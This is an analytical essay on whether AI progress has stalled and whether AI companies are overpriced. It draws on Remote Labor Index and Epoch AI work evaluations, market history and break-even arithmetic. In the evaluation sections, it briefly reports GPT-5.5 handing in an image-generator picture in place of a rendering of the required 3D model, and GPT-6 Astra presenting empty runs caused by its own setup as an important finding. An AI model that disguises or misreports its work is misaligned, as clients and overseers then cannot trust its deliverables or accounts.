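High benchmark scores can also overstate usefulness. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for the tests. Progress is also uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where an Anthropic model led with 167. Storm had listed code generation among the specialised tools that work well without vast spending,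 but by 2026 the top models on coding tests were expensive, general-purpose ones.

Epoch also tested models on a strategy video game, *Slay the Spire*, which bears on Storm's claim that LLMs fail outside their training data. In six months the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Because the game is nearly ten years old and players have written a great deal about it, the researchers also used a sequel released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, so it was not just repeating advice about the old game, though it was well behind top human players, who win about 95%.

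METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate, because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence to avoid helping its rivals. The estimated speed-up is still the opposite of what Storm expected. But Marcus would expect AI to do best on well-specified tasks, so the estimate does not address his objection.

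### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work much closer to what Marcus has in mind. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an AI agent receives a real freelance job with the client's brief and files, such as a 3D model of a ring, an animated advertisement or a floor plan. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

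The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), adds that the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork and were worth over $144,000 in total. Half of them took a person more than 11.5 hours. The best results have risen quickly:

| Model | Date of result | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
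| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% | about 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | about 99 |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Some of the rise reflects better equipment. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which had the same budget and kind of set-up as each other, scored only 6.3% and 8.3%. Better equipment cannot easily explain a rise from those scores to 41.3% in four months.

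So the claim that progress has stalled is wrong even for work that no program can verify. Marcus's line between verifiable and unverifiable work is also not very sharp. The Center for AI Safety found that agents finished some digital art in minutes, though no formal test exists for good art. They failed to transcribe music, which has a fairly definite right answer. Success did not fall as projects got longer, so the obstacle was the type of work, not its length.

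On one point, though, the index strongly supports Marcus. Human grading is slow and expensive, so the researchers built an AI judge to replace it and tuned it on older models until its grades matched the human ones. On newer models it was far too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's where people passed 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, not from the 3D model it was supposed to show. To catch this, a judge has to open the model in the right software and look at it, whereas Lean rejects a false proof immediately.

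Whether a 41.3% success rate saves a client money depends on the cost of checking the work. The average project on the index was worth about $600. Suppose a client spends $150 on an AI attempt and hires a freelancer at full price whenever the attempt fails. At 15.8%, the rate Fable 5 reached in July, the client saves an average of $95 in freelancer fees per project, which does not cover the $150. At 41.3%, the saving is $248, so the client comes out ahead if checking costs less than $98. The client cannot skip the check, since nobody knows beforehand which attempts will succeed. Some checks may require an expert, such as a jeweller for the engagement ring, where Fable 5's model looked convincing until someone examined the prongs closely.

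### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI has tested whether AI can do its staff's work. The October 2026 round used 11 tasks from five kinds of work at Epoch: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. Each of six models got roughly the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. The models had one attempt at each task and no help. Staff marked the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task.

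Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. The work on every task would have been sent back for correction if a person had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty runs as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's charts but still produced one too cluttered to read.

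*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% in the November round, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to settle for their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better human work. The AI judge had similarly been too generous to other models.

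The "none on any task" result is less damning than it sounds, because Epoch drops tasks that AI can already do. For example, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. The eleven tasks also come from a single research organisation, so they are a narrow sample of office work.

It therefore remains unclear whether AI can be reliable on work that is hard to check, though it is improving. Hong and colleagues expect AI to become reliable enough for more tasks one at a time, with a much larger economic effect as it does. Epoch researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job. AI failed every task, but he forecast that it would no longer fail them all by the end of the decade. Even if he is right, that may be too late to recover the cost of a chip bought in 2025, which Storm expects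 to be obsolete within two or three years.

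## Can AI transform the economy while AI companies are overpriced?

Even if AI soon becomes reliable at every kind of work, shares in the companies that sell it could still cost too much. A model's abilities affect what a company is worth only through a series of steps, and any step can fail after all the earlier ones have held:

1. A model can do a task. If no model can, the capability claim is right and the other steps never begin.
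2. Customers use it. Reorganising work around a new technology can take decades. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, point out that electricity supplied only 5% of mechanical power in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80%.
3. Customers pay for it. A free version may be good enough for them. In 2025, about 95% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid nothing.
4. The seller makes a profit. Rivals may force the price down until it barely covers the cost of computing.
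5. The profit lasts. Customers may leave when a rival offers something similar for less. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese developer DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.
6. Investors discount the profit to work out what it is worth today. If their discount rate rises, the shares lose value even though the profit stays the same.

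Even when every step holds, AI companies are overpriced if investors paid for larger profits than the companies end up earning.

Suppose businesses save $1,000 billion a year by using AI. They pay the sellers $200 billion for it, and the sellers spend $150 billion on running it. That leaves a profit of $50 billion, which makes the sellers worth $1,000 billion at a discount rate of 9% and growth of 4%. If a rival then forces the sellers to cut their prices by a tenth, revenue drops to $180 billion while costs stay the same. Profit falls to $30 billion, and the sellers are worth $600 billion. Their shares should fall by 40%, although AI does the same work as before and customers are $20 billion a year better off. Value capture, the share of the benefits that the sellers keep as profit, has dropped from 5% to 3%.

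### Four combinations

AI can succeed or disappoint, and its shares can be overpriced or not, which gives four combinations:

| | Shares overpriced | Shares not overpriced |
|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds | Chinese AI shares in mid-2026 | Nvidia in June 2025 |
| AI disappoints | The outcome Storm forecasts | A long-shot start-up, bought at a price that reflected the odds |

Nobody can observe fundamental value, so putting a real case in the table takes some judgement.

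*In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in late October that the STAR50, an index of AI and chip companies in mainland China, had fallen 40% in less than four months, wiping out about $480 billion. At its height the index had traded at nearly 250 times earnings. Yet the economist Dean Baker points out in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (2026) that Chinese AI was gaining world market share while the stocks fell. Traders could name no obvious trigger, but they mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States and others would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. A ban would reduce future profits, so part of the fall may be a reasonable response to bad news. Overpricing is still the likelier explanation for most of it, because a price of 250 times earnings is justified only if very little goes wrong.

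In June 2025, Nvidia's shares were at a record high and the company was close to becoming the first worth $4 trillion (Vlastelica, 2025, *Nvidia breakout puts $4 trillion market value within reach*). Buyers at that price do not appear to have overpaid. Nvidia's revenue was $82 billion in the quarter ending in April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier, and Baker still put the company's value above $5 trillion on 2 November 2026. The revenue is better evidence than the later share price, which could itself be too high.

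Storm expects both disappointments at once, with weak productivity gains and a collapse of the boom.

AI companies can also be fairly priced even if AI never transforms the economy. People tend to overlook this possibility because they assume that investors who lost everything must have been foolish. Suppose a company building household robots has a 10% chance of being worth $10 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. Ignoring interest, $1 billion is a fair price. If the robots never work, investors who paid that price will lose all their money without having overpaid.

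### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025, an advance in AI caused the largest one-day loss of market value any company had ever suffered. DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released its open-weight model R1 on 20 January. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. The computing used to train R1's base model cost an estimated $5.6 million or so, excluding earlier research and experiments, while the Stanford AI Index had estimated $79 million for GPT-4. Most of DeepSeek's cost figures came from the company itself, and analysts later doubted them.

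Investors took a week to react. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 16.86% and the company lost $589 billion in market value, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Other chip makers' shares fell by double-digit percentages, according to Nusca (2025).

The capability claim cannot explain this fall, because R1 showed that good AI was easier to make than investors had thought. Investors worried that developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips, so the news was bad for Nvidia but not obviously bad for its customers. Meta, a large buyer, gained 1.9% between the Friday and the Monday.

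So far, the worry has proved wrong. Cheaper AI led people to use much more of it, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. Taboga found that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many developers' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Nvidia's shares had recovered by June 2025, and that October it became the first company worth $5 trillion (Smith, 2025, *Nvidia is officially the world’s first $5 trillion company*). The investors who sold in January were not necessarily foolish, because they had no guarantee that use would grow faster than the number of chips per task would shrink.

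In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was also close to the best closed models. This time the price was close too. Running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so K3 gave no reason to expect weaker demand for chips. Taboga compared share prices around the two releases:

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
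|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

The market as a whole fell by the same amount both times, but in July two other Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell the most. Taboga attributes this to the two companies selling little besides models. Alibaba and Xiaomi also develop good open-weight models, but they can make money from them through their shops, phones or cloud services. Taboga does not treat these figures as proof, because companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again.

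### Who keeps the benefits?

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, doubts that any AI company will dominate its market as Google dominated search. Google and Facebook had network effects, meaning each new user made the product more useful to the others. "If you were on Facebook, I needed to be on Facebook," Furman told Sweet (2026), in *Who’ll win AI race?*. But one person's use of ChatGPT doesn't stop another from using Claude. The AI companies' valuations and capital expenditure are what Furman would expect of businesses trying to win most of the market, but he considers it far from certain that any of them will. Customers can also switch easily. In a conversation published by Paul Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, Furman said that if a customer complains to Claude about its bills, Claude will suggest trying ChatGPT and provide a file for moving over.

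Furman also thinks that most customers will not need the newest models, which he compares to cars that can go 500 miles an hour and matter only to racing drivers. The comparison works for jobs that AI already does well, such as summarising a document, but less well for jobs that only the newest models can do. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, the best agent of October 2025 failed nearly every freelance project, so a client who wants that work done cannot rely on last year's model. But if open-weight models are typically six to seven months behind, as on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the leading company can charge extra for each new ability for only about half a year before anyone can download something similar. To keep its profits, it would have to keep producing new abilities and paying for the research and chips they require.

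In *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, Baker (2026) argues that this business cannot support trillion-dollar companies. He notes that American companies charge up to $40 for a million output tokens from their best models, but that OpenAI and Anthropic both sell smaller models at 50 cents. A million tokens is enough for about 75 twenty-page papers. To bring in $500 billion a year at 50 cents per million tokens, the companies would have to sell a billion billion tokens, or 75 trillion papers, more than 9,000 for every person on Earth.

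Counting the text in papers makes the total sound more absurd than it is, because most of the growth in AI use comes from agents, which read files, write code and check their own work, and nobody reads most of the text. Baker also leaves out what customers pay for the text they send in. But his main point, which does not depend on the papers, is that if customers are content with cheap models, sellers need an enormous volume to earn what their valuations imply.

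How far customers have moved to cheap models is disputed. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter in which closed models handled about 80% of tokens between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. By July 2026, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, down from 64% in January 2025, although their own traffic had grown nearly fortyfold over that period. At the average prices of 2025, 23% of the tokens would still bring in about 70% of the revenue, but prices have changed since, so the true share could be well above or below that. OpenRouter's customers can also switch more easily than most, because the marketplace exists to let them choose between models.

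Elsewhere, Taboga expects customers to be slower to leave. They buy a service that includes software tools, search, security promises and someone to hold responsible when things go wrong, none of which come with a downloaded model. Chat histories and connections to a company's own systems are also awkward to move. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect in a mathematical model. As more people use an application, its owner learns to adapt the underlying AI model more cheaply, which makes it attractive to stay with that model when a competitor arrives. Having a good model was also not enough for Moonshot, which had to stop taking new subscribers days after K3's release because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

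Taboga draws a parallel with free software in the 1990s. Established software companies feared that free programs such as Linux would destroy their profits, but they survived by selling hosting, support and services around them. Microsoft, once hostile to Linux, now runs it for its cloud customers. Profits moved to other parts of the industry, and companies that sold only what had become free suffered. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that lasting value does not lie in making models, however well a company makes them, and that the firms best placed to earn from AI "are not yet obvious".

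In late November 2026, in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, Krugman (2026) granted for the sake of argument that AI would speed up growth and shift income from workers to owners of capital, so that profits would rise rapidly. Even then, he wrote, high share prices make sense only if today's leading AI companies collect those profits. In his view, the market had been treating the hyperscalers as future Microsofts, which earn huge profits for decades, when they might be future WorldComs, like the American telecom company that went bankrupt in 2002.

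The comparison fits some companies better than others. Microsoft is one of the hyperscalers, and its profits from office software would survive a price war in AI. The economist Brad DeLong thinks Google, Facebook and Amazon are spending on AI to protect the profits of their existing platforms, not to make money from AI itself. If so, their AI businesses could lose money for years and still be worth having. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such platforms to protect, so they could more plausibly end up like WorldCom.

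### A small chance of an enormous payoff

Furman stops short of calling AI a bubble, partly because he wrongly called Tesla one in April 2017, when it became worth more than Ford or General Motors. Tesla made fewer than 100,000 cars a year at the time, while the other two each made millions. Its shares have since risen about 2,000%, so they would have to lose more than 95% of their value to return to the price he thought was too high.

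His other reason is what he calls "small probabilities of infinity". Investors don't need to think it likely that a company such as Anthropic will take over much of the economy. They only need to think it possible. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of being worth $20 trillion and a 95% chance of being worth $200 billion:

0.05 × $20,000 billion + 0.95 × $200 billion = $1,000 billion + $190 billion = $1,190 billion

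Suppose a company has a 95% chance of being worth $200 billion and a 5% chance of being worth $20 trillion. Ignoring interest and any extra return for risk, a fair price for it is $1.19 trillion. If it sells at that price, its shares will probably fall by 83%, which would look like a burst bubble even though nobody overpaid. If the less likely outcome happens instead, the shares will rise almost seventeenfold.

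This makes a crash in one company's shares weak evidence that they had been overpriced. It also makes the price very hard to check, because nobody can tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance of something that has never happened. With a 2% chance of the $20 trillion outcome, the fair value would be $596 billion, and buyers at $1,190 billion would have paid about double.

Prices like this are easier to check when several companies have them, because only one company can take over everything. If ten rivals each have a 5% chance of being the sole winner, a fair price for all ten together is $11.9 trillion. That reflects a 50% chance that one of them wins and a 50% chance that none does, in which case the ten are worth $2 trillion together. With twenty such companies, the chances would add up to 100%. If investors valued thirty companies this way, the chances would add up to 150%, so at least some of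 the shares would have to be overpriced, whatever AI could do.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with Furman's own view of competition. If customers can switch easily and older models are good enough for most of them, even the company with the best AI may not be able to collect $20 trillion. A huge payoff requires both extraordinary capabilities and a way to keep rivals out. A company might have both if its AI sped up its own research so much that nobody could catch up.

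### The dot-com crash and the internet

The internet is the best-known case of a technology that succeeded while its investors lost heavily. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. By Baker's figures, the Nasdaq lost almost 80% of its value from the peak, and the S&P 500 lost half.

In *Will Gravity Pull Down the AI Bubble?*, Baker thinks Cisco Systems is a better guide to today's AI giants than the hopeless companies that failed in the dot-com crash. Cisco made much of the equipment that carried internet traffic. He notes that its shares rose more than 2,000% between the start of 1996 and their peak in 2000, when it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. They lost more than 85% over the next three years, although Cisco stayed in business and is still profitable. Someone who had bought in early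 1996 still had roughly three times their money at the bottom, so the damage depended on when people bought. Shares in companies with little connection to the internet also fell, with Ford and McDonald's both losing about 70%.

The internet kept growing through the worst of the crash. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) reports about 23,000 web servers in mid-1995, 30 million in mid-2001 and 65 million in mid-2005. Productivity growth, averaged over three years, rose from about 1% a year in the 1990s to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005, though the internet may not account for all of the increase.

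Telecom companies had also laid far more optical fibre than people needed at the time. WorldCom went bankrupt after an accounting fraud that had hidden its costs, and its shareholders lost everything. The telephone company Verizon later bought what remained of the business, including its network. The fibre was useful, but most of the benefit went to later owners and to customers who got cheaper connections.

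Railways followed a similar course much earlier. American track grew from 23 miles in 1830 to 2,808 in 1840, and lines later began to spread west of the Mississippi. Soon afterwards, share prices fell before and during 1857, and railway shares fell more than others. Railways still went on to dominate American transport.

### How fair prices can rise and fall like a bubble

Pástor and Veronesi, finance professors at the University of Chicago, showed that prices could follow this path even if investors made no mistakes. In their model, a new technology arrives and nobody knows whether it will make the economy more productive. A few companies try it first, and investors gradually learn how good it is by watching them. If it looks good enough, the whole economy adopts it and cannot go back.

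At the start, uncertainty about growth raises the price of the companies that use the technology, because fast growth adds more value than slow growth takes away. The example company was worth $1,000 billion if its profits grew at 4% a year, $833 billion at 3% and $1,250 billion at 5%. If investors think 3% and 5% are equally likely, they should pay the average of the values at those two rates, about $1,042 billion, even though they still expect growth of 4% on average.

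Good news then pushes the price up further, but it also makes the whole economy more likely to adopt the technology, which changes the risk. While the technology is small, investors can hold a few of its shares among many others, and its failure would hardly hurt them. Once everyone depends on it, holding other shares no longer protects investors from a disappointment, so they demand a higher return, which means they raise the discount rate. Suppose good news raises the company's expected growth to 5% and its value to $1,250 billion. If investors then raise their discount rate from 9% to 12%, the company is worth only $714 billion, less than before the good news. Higher expected profits usually have the larger effect early on, and the higher discount rate has the larger effect later, so the price rises and then falls.

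Pástor and Veronesi argue that investors don't see these regular falls coming because nobody knows in advance which technologies will succeed. They simulated 50,000 histories, and the economy adopted the new technology in only about 2% of them. In those histories, prices on average rose and fell like a bubble. In the rest, they drifted down slightly. Across all 50,000, investors earned the return they had expected. People find bubbles in every technological revolution because they look back only at the technologies that became revolutions.

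The internet data fit the model well. Nasdaq shares fell from 8.5 times the companies' book value (roughly, what they own minus what they owe) to 3.2 times in 2.7 years, a drop of 5.3. The model, with some settings adjusted for a fast-spreading technology, produced a drop of 4.5 over the same length of time. Between 1997 and mid-2002, the Nasdaq also became about twice as sensitive to movements in the rest of the market. The model predicts such an increase as a technology's risks spread to everyone.

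This doesn't show that investors in 1999 were rational. If a mania ended in panic, prices would also swing more and technology shares would fall along with everything else. Pástor and Veronesi date the internet's large-scale adoption to 2002 partly because share prices stopped falling then, so the prices can't independently confirm that date. The two explanations differ on whether prices were ever wrong, and because of Fama's joint-hypothesis problem, prices alone can't settle that. If the model is right about AI, a fall in AI shares could mean that AI is succeeding, and the claim that AI companies are overpriced would have been false all along.

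Pástor and Veronesi also tested a version in which companies keep the extra profit from a new technology for only a few years, after which all the gains go to workers. They wrote that new technology tends to benefit "workers and consumers, not producers" in the long run. Prices still rise and fall in this version, but less sharply.

### Why AI may leave less behind

The fibre that telecom companies laid in the 1990s was still usable when demand caught up years later. Chips do not last as long. Bernstein and Cummings report that technology firms generally expect AI chips to earn money for five or six years, while Storm expects them to be obsolete within two or three. At a discount rate of 9%, a dollar of fibre revenue that comes five years late is still worth 65 cents, but a chip that lasts five years earns nothing if its customers come five years late. That is why Bernstein and Cummings describe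 AI companies as being in a race against time. Electricity could take 30 years to spread because its equipment did not all have to be replaced every five years. The buildings and power connections of data centres will last longer than the chips, but a burst AI bubble would probably leave the next owners with less they could use than the telecom bubble did.

Other differences favour AI investors. Much of the fibre lay unused after the crash, but the developers of popular AI models have been short of computing capacity, as Moonshot was after releasing K3. Established companies with profits from other businesses do most of the building, though Krugman notes that their cash flow no longer covers it and they have begun to borrow. He also remembers bars showing business news instead of sports in the late 1990s, and says he sees no popular obsession like that now. But retail investors in China behaved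 more like those of 1999. When the robot maker Unitree listed on the stock market, they applied for 8,000 times as many shares as were available to them, and the shares have halved since trading began in August.

### Is a share price just a bet on capabilities?

The price of an AI company's shares reflects investors' forecast of its profits, which depends partly on what they expect AI to be able to do. News that AI had stopped improving would immediately lower most AI share prices. This gives some support to the objection that nobody can call the shares overpriced without also making a claim about capabilities.

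News of a capable new model can raise some AI companies' share prices and lower others, so these prices reflect more than bets on capabilities. In January 2025, such news cut Nvidia's value by a sixth while Meta's rose. In July 2026, Zhipu lost a third of its value in two days after similar news, while Xiaomi gained. The effect on each company depended on what it sold and who its competitors were.

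Wang and Chen found similar differences when they examined the AI industry layer by layer in May 2026. They judged that large revenues supported much of the value of the big listed suppliers of AI infrastructure. They saw signs of a bubble in privately held model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data centre projects. Both groups depend on the same progress in AI, so a view about that progress cannot explain why only one looks overpriced.

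People can also agree about the technology and disagree about what the shares are worth. Bernstein told Krugman that AI was likely to raise productivity significantly and might even transform the economy, but that it was also "probably a bubble". These claims are consistent because the first is about the technology and the second is about share prices.

Claims about AI capabilities and claims about asset prices overlap most for a company whose value rests on a small chance of an enormous payoff. An investor who cuts that chance from 5% to 2% because the technology looks less promising is making both claims. But another investor might make the same cut without thinking any less of the technology, because they expect rivals to copy it within months.

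## Which evidence counts for or against each claim?

The same news can count heavily for or against one of the four claims and barely touch another. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, makes it possible to say how much it should count. For a claim C and a piece of evidence E:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)]

P(C) is how probable the claim seemed before seeing the evidence. P(E | C) is how likely the evidence was if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is how likely it was if the claim is false.

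Suppose somebody gives each of the four claims a 50% chance, and then an AI model sets a new benchmark record. If AI had stopped improving, a record would be unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 0.1. If AI were still improving, the probability might be 0.8. The capability claim drops to 11%:

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.45 = 11%

For the price claim, the record might be 0.75 likely if AI shares are overpriced and 0.8 likely if they are not. The two differ slightly because shares are sometimes overpriced precisely because the technology is disappointing. The price claim drops only to 48%:

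0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.375 / 0.775 = 48%

These probabilities are illustrative, and only the ratio within each pair matters. If a second record counted as much as the first, it would lower the probability of the capability claim from 11% to under 2%. It should count for much less, because successive records tend to come from the same few companies using similar methods.

The result also depends on which capability claim is being tested. Marcus expects AI to keep setting records on work that a computer can check. A new record might have a 70% chance if he is right and an 80% chance if he is wrong, so it would lower the probability of his claim only from 50% to 47%. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge AI's work on freelance projects, is much stronger evidence against him.

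### A table of evidence

In the table below, "strong" means a clear result would move a claim's probability from 50% to below 25% or above 75%. "None" means the result would leave the probability between 45% and 55%, and "weak" covers everything in between. The entries are judgements, and someone with different estimates would change a few of them.

| Evidence | Capability claim | Earnings claim | Overbuilding claim | Price claim |
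|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark records | strong | weak | weak | none |
| Adoption surveys | weak | weak | weak | none |
| Productivity | weak | weak | none | none |
| AI revenue | weak | strong | strong | weak |
| Capital expenditure | none | weak | strong | weak |
| Borrowing | none | weak | weak | weak |
| Price-earnings ratios | none | none | none | weak |
| Price falls | none | weak | weak | weak |
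| Polls of fund managers | none | weak | weak | weak |

None of the evidence on whether AI shares are overpriced is strong, because of Fama's joint-hypothesis problem. A high price could mean that a share is overpriced, or that it is fairly priced and its buyers accept a low return. Weak evidence can still add up: three independent facts, each twice as likely if the shares are overpriced as if they aren't, would raise the probability that they are overpriced from 50% to 89%. But the facts people usually cite are not independent. Three valuation ratios for the same index all use the same price, so a high price pushes up all three.

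Adoption surveys are weaker evidence about earnings than they seem because they count users, not payments. A company that lets its staff use a free chatbot counts as an adopter. The 95% of companies that saw no return in MIT's 2025 report would also count as adopters.

Productivity figures are slow to reflect a new technology because firms need time to reorganise their work around it. Suppose national productivity growth has a 0.3 chance of rising within a few years if AI works well, and a 0.15 chance if it does not, since other things also raise productivity. A rise would then lower the probability of the capability claim, that AI does not work well, from 50% to 33%, but no rise would increase it only to 55%. Even a clear rise would be weak evidence about earnings, because the gains might go to customers and workers.

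Falls in share prices have no bearing on the capability claim, because some shares fall when investors expect AI to work well. Adobe's shares fell 38% in 2026 as investors worried that other companies' AI tools would reduce the need for its design software, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). Chip makers' shares also fell, by about 24% between June and 19 October. Someone who sold both may have thought that AI would replace Adobe's products and that companies were buying too many chips.

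AI revenue and capital expenditure are strong evidence about overbuilding only when compared with each other. Spending $700 billion on data centres is sensible if customers will pay enough to use them.

### Kupperman's break-even arithmetic

Harris Kupperman published his calculation in *Global Crossing Is Reborn…*, an August 2025 post on his investment blog. He makes the overbuilding claim but rejects the capability claim. He uses AI every day and writes, "I am not here to belittle AI, it's the future". He compares the boom to Global Crossing, a company that laid optical fibre in the 1990s and went bankrupt, although people still use the fibre. In his view, the company overestimated what customers would pay.

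The calculation needs only one formula:

R = (D + y × K) / m

K is the cost of the data centres, and D is the value they lose each year through wear and obsolescence. The owner wants a yearly return of y on K. The gross margin, m, is the share of revenue left after the cost of running the service, and R is the yearly revenue required.

For 2025, Kupperman put K at $400 billion, D at $40 billion and m at 25%, admitting that he chose the margin only because it "just sounds right". With y at zero, the formula gives the break-even figure of $160 billion a year. With y at 20%, it gives (40 + 80) / 0.25 = $480 billion.

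His estimate of $40 billion a year assumes an average life of ten years, which does not follow from his own figures. He says that about a quarter of the cost goes on land and buildings, which last 30 years, another 40% on power, cooling and wiring, which last about ten, and 35% on chips, which he expects to be obsolete in three to five. If chips last five years, the yearly loss in value is $3 billion on buildings, $16 billion on power systems and $28 billion on chips, or $47 billion in all. The chips would have to last almost seven years to bring the total down to $40 billion. His estimate is therefore too low, which favours the companies he is criticising.

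Spending has since grown a great deal. *AI Bubble* (Landoni and Wang, 2025, updated with figures to October 2026) puts the combined spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at about $411 billion in 2025. The four companies' guidance for 2026 adds up to about $732.5 billion, though some of that is not for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Meta plans to spend 65 to 72% of its previous year's revenue, and Microsoft 62%. Kupperman had asked what would happen if spending doubled in 2026, and the guidance comes close to that.

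The table applies his cost shares and his 25% margin to both years, with different lives for the chips:

| Life of a chip | Break-even revenue on $400bn (2025) | Break-even revenue on $732.5bn (2026) | Revenue for a 20% return on $732.5bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $357bn | $654bn | $1,240bn |
| 3 years | $264bn | $483bn | $1,069bn |
| 5 years | $189bn | $347bn | $933bn |
| 6 years | $171bn | $313bn | $899bn |
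| Ten years for everything | $160bn | $293bn | $879bn |

The top two rows apply if chips become obsolete in two or three years, as Storm expects. The next two apply if they last five or six years, as the technology firms generally expect. Shortening the lifespan from six years to three raises the break-even revenue by 55%.

Slok (2026), who made one of the best-known price claims in July 2025, says a data centre has a useful life of 20 years. If everything in it lasted that long, the 2026 spending would need only $147 billion a year to break even. The building may well last 20 years, but the owner would have to replace five-year chips three times in that period.

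For a 20% return, the life of a chip matters less than the margin and the required return. Doubling the margin to 50% halves every figure in the table. Kupperman's method also applies the 20% return to the full original cost every year, although the money tied up shrinks as the equipment loses value. Applying it to half the cost, roughly the average amount tied up over the equipment's life, cuts the figure for five-year chips from $933 billion to $640 billion.

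Boston Consulting Group is much more optimistic. Landoni and Wang cite its October 2026 estimate that a gigawatt of AI data centres costs $42.1 billion to build and needs $15 billion a year to cover running costs, depreciation and the cost of capital. For $732.5 billion of construction, that is about $261 billion a year. Kupperman's formula gives the same figure if chips last five years, the return is 10% and the margin is about 61%. The consultants and Kupperman differ mainly over how much of each dollar of revenue will go to running AI. The investor David Cahn estimated in July 2026 that the year's construction would need $1.5 trillion of revenue over its lifetime. Over five years, that is $300 billion a year, which is between the consultants' estimate and the break-even figure for five-year chips.

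### Has revenue caught up?

Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion. The four hyperscalers' data centres need about $541 billion a year, eight times that amount, to break even on the combined spending of 2025 and 2026, assuming chips last five years and the margin is 25%. In 2025, the same calculation gave a requirement of 9 to 13 times the estimated revenue of the entire field. The ratio has therefore fallen even if every other AI company earns nothing, which is evidence against the overbuilding claim. But the gap is still wide, and each further year of building adds to the requirement.

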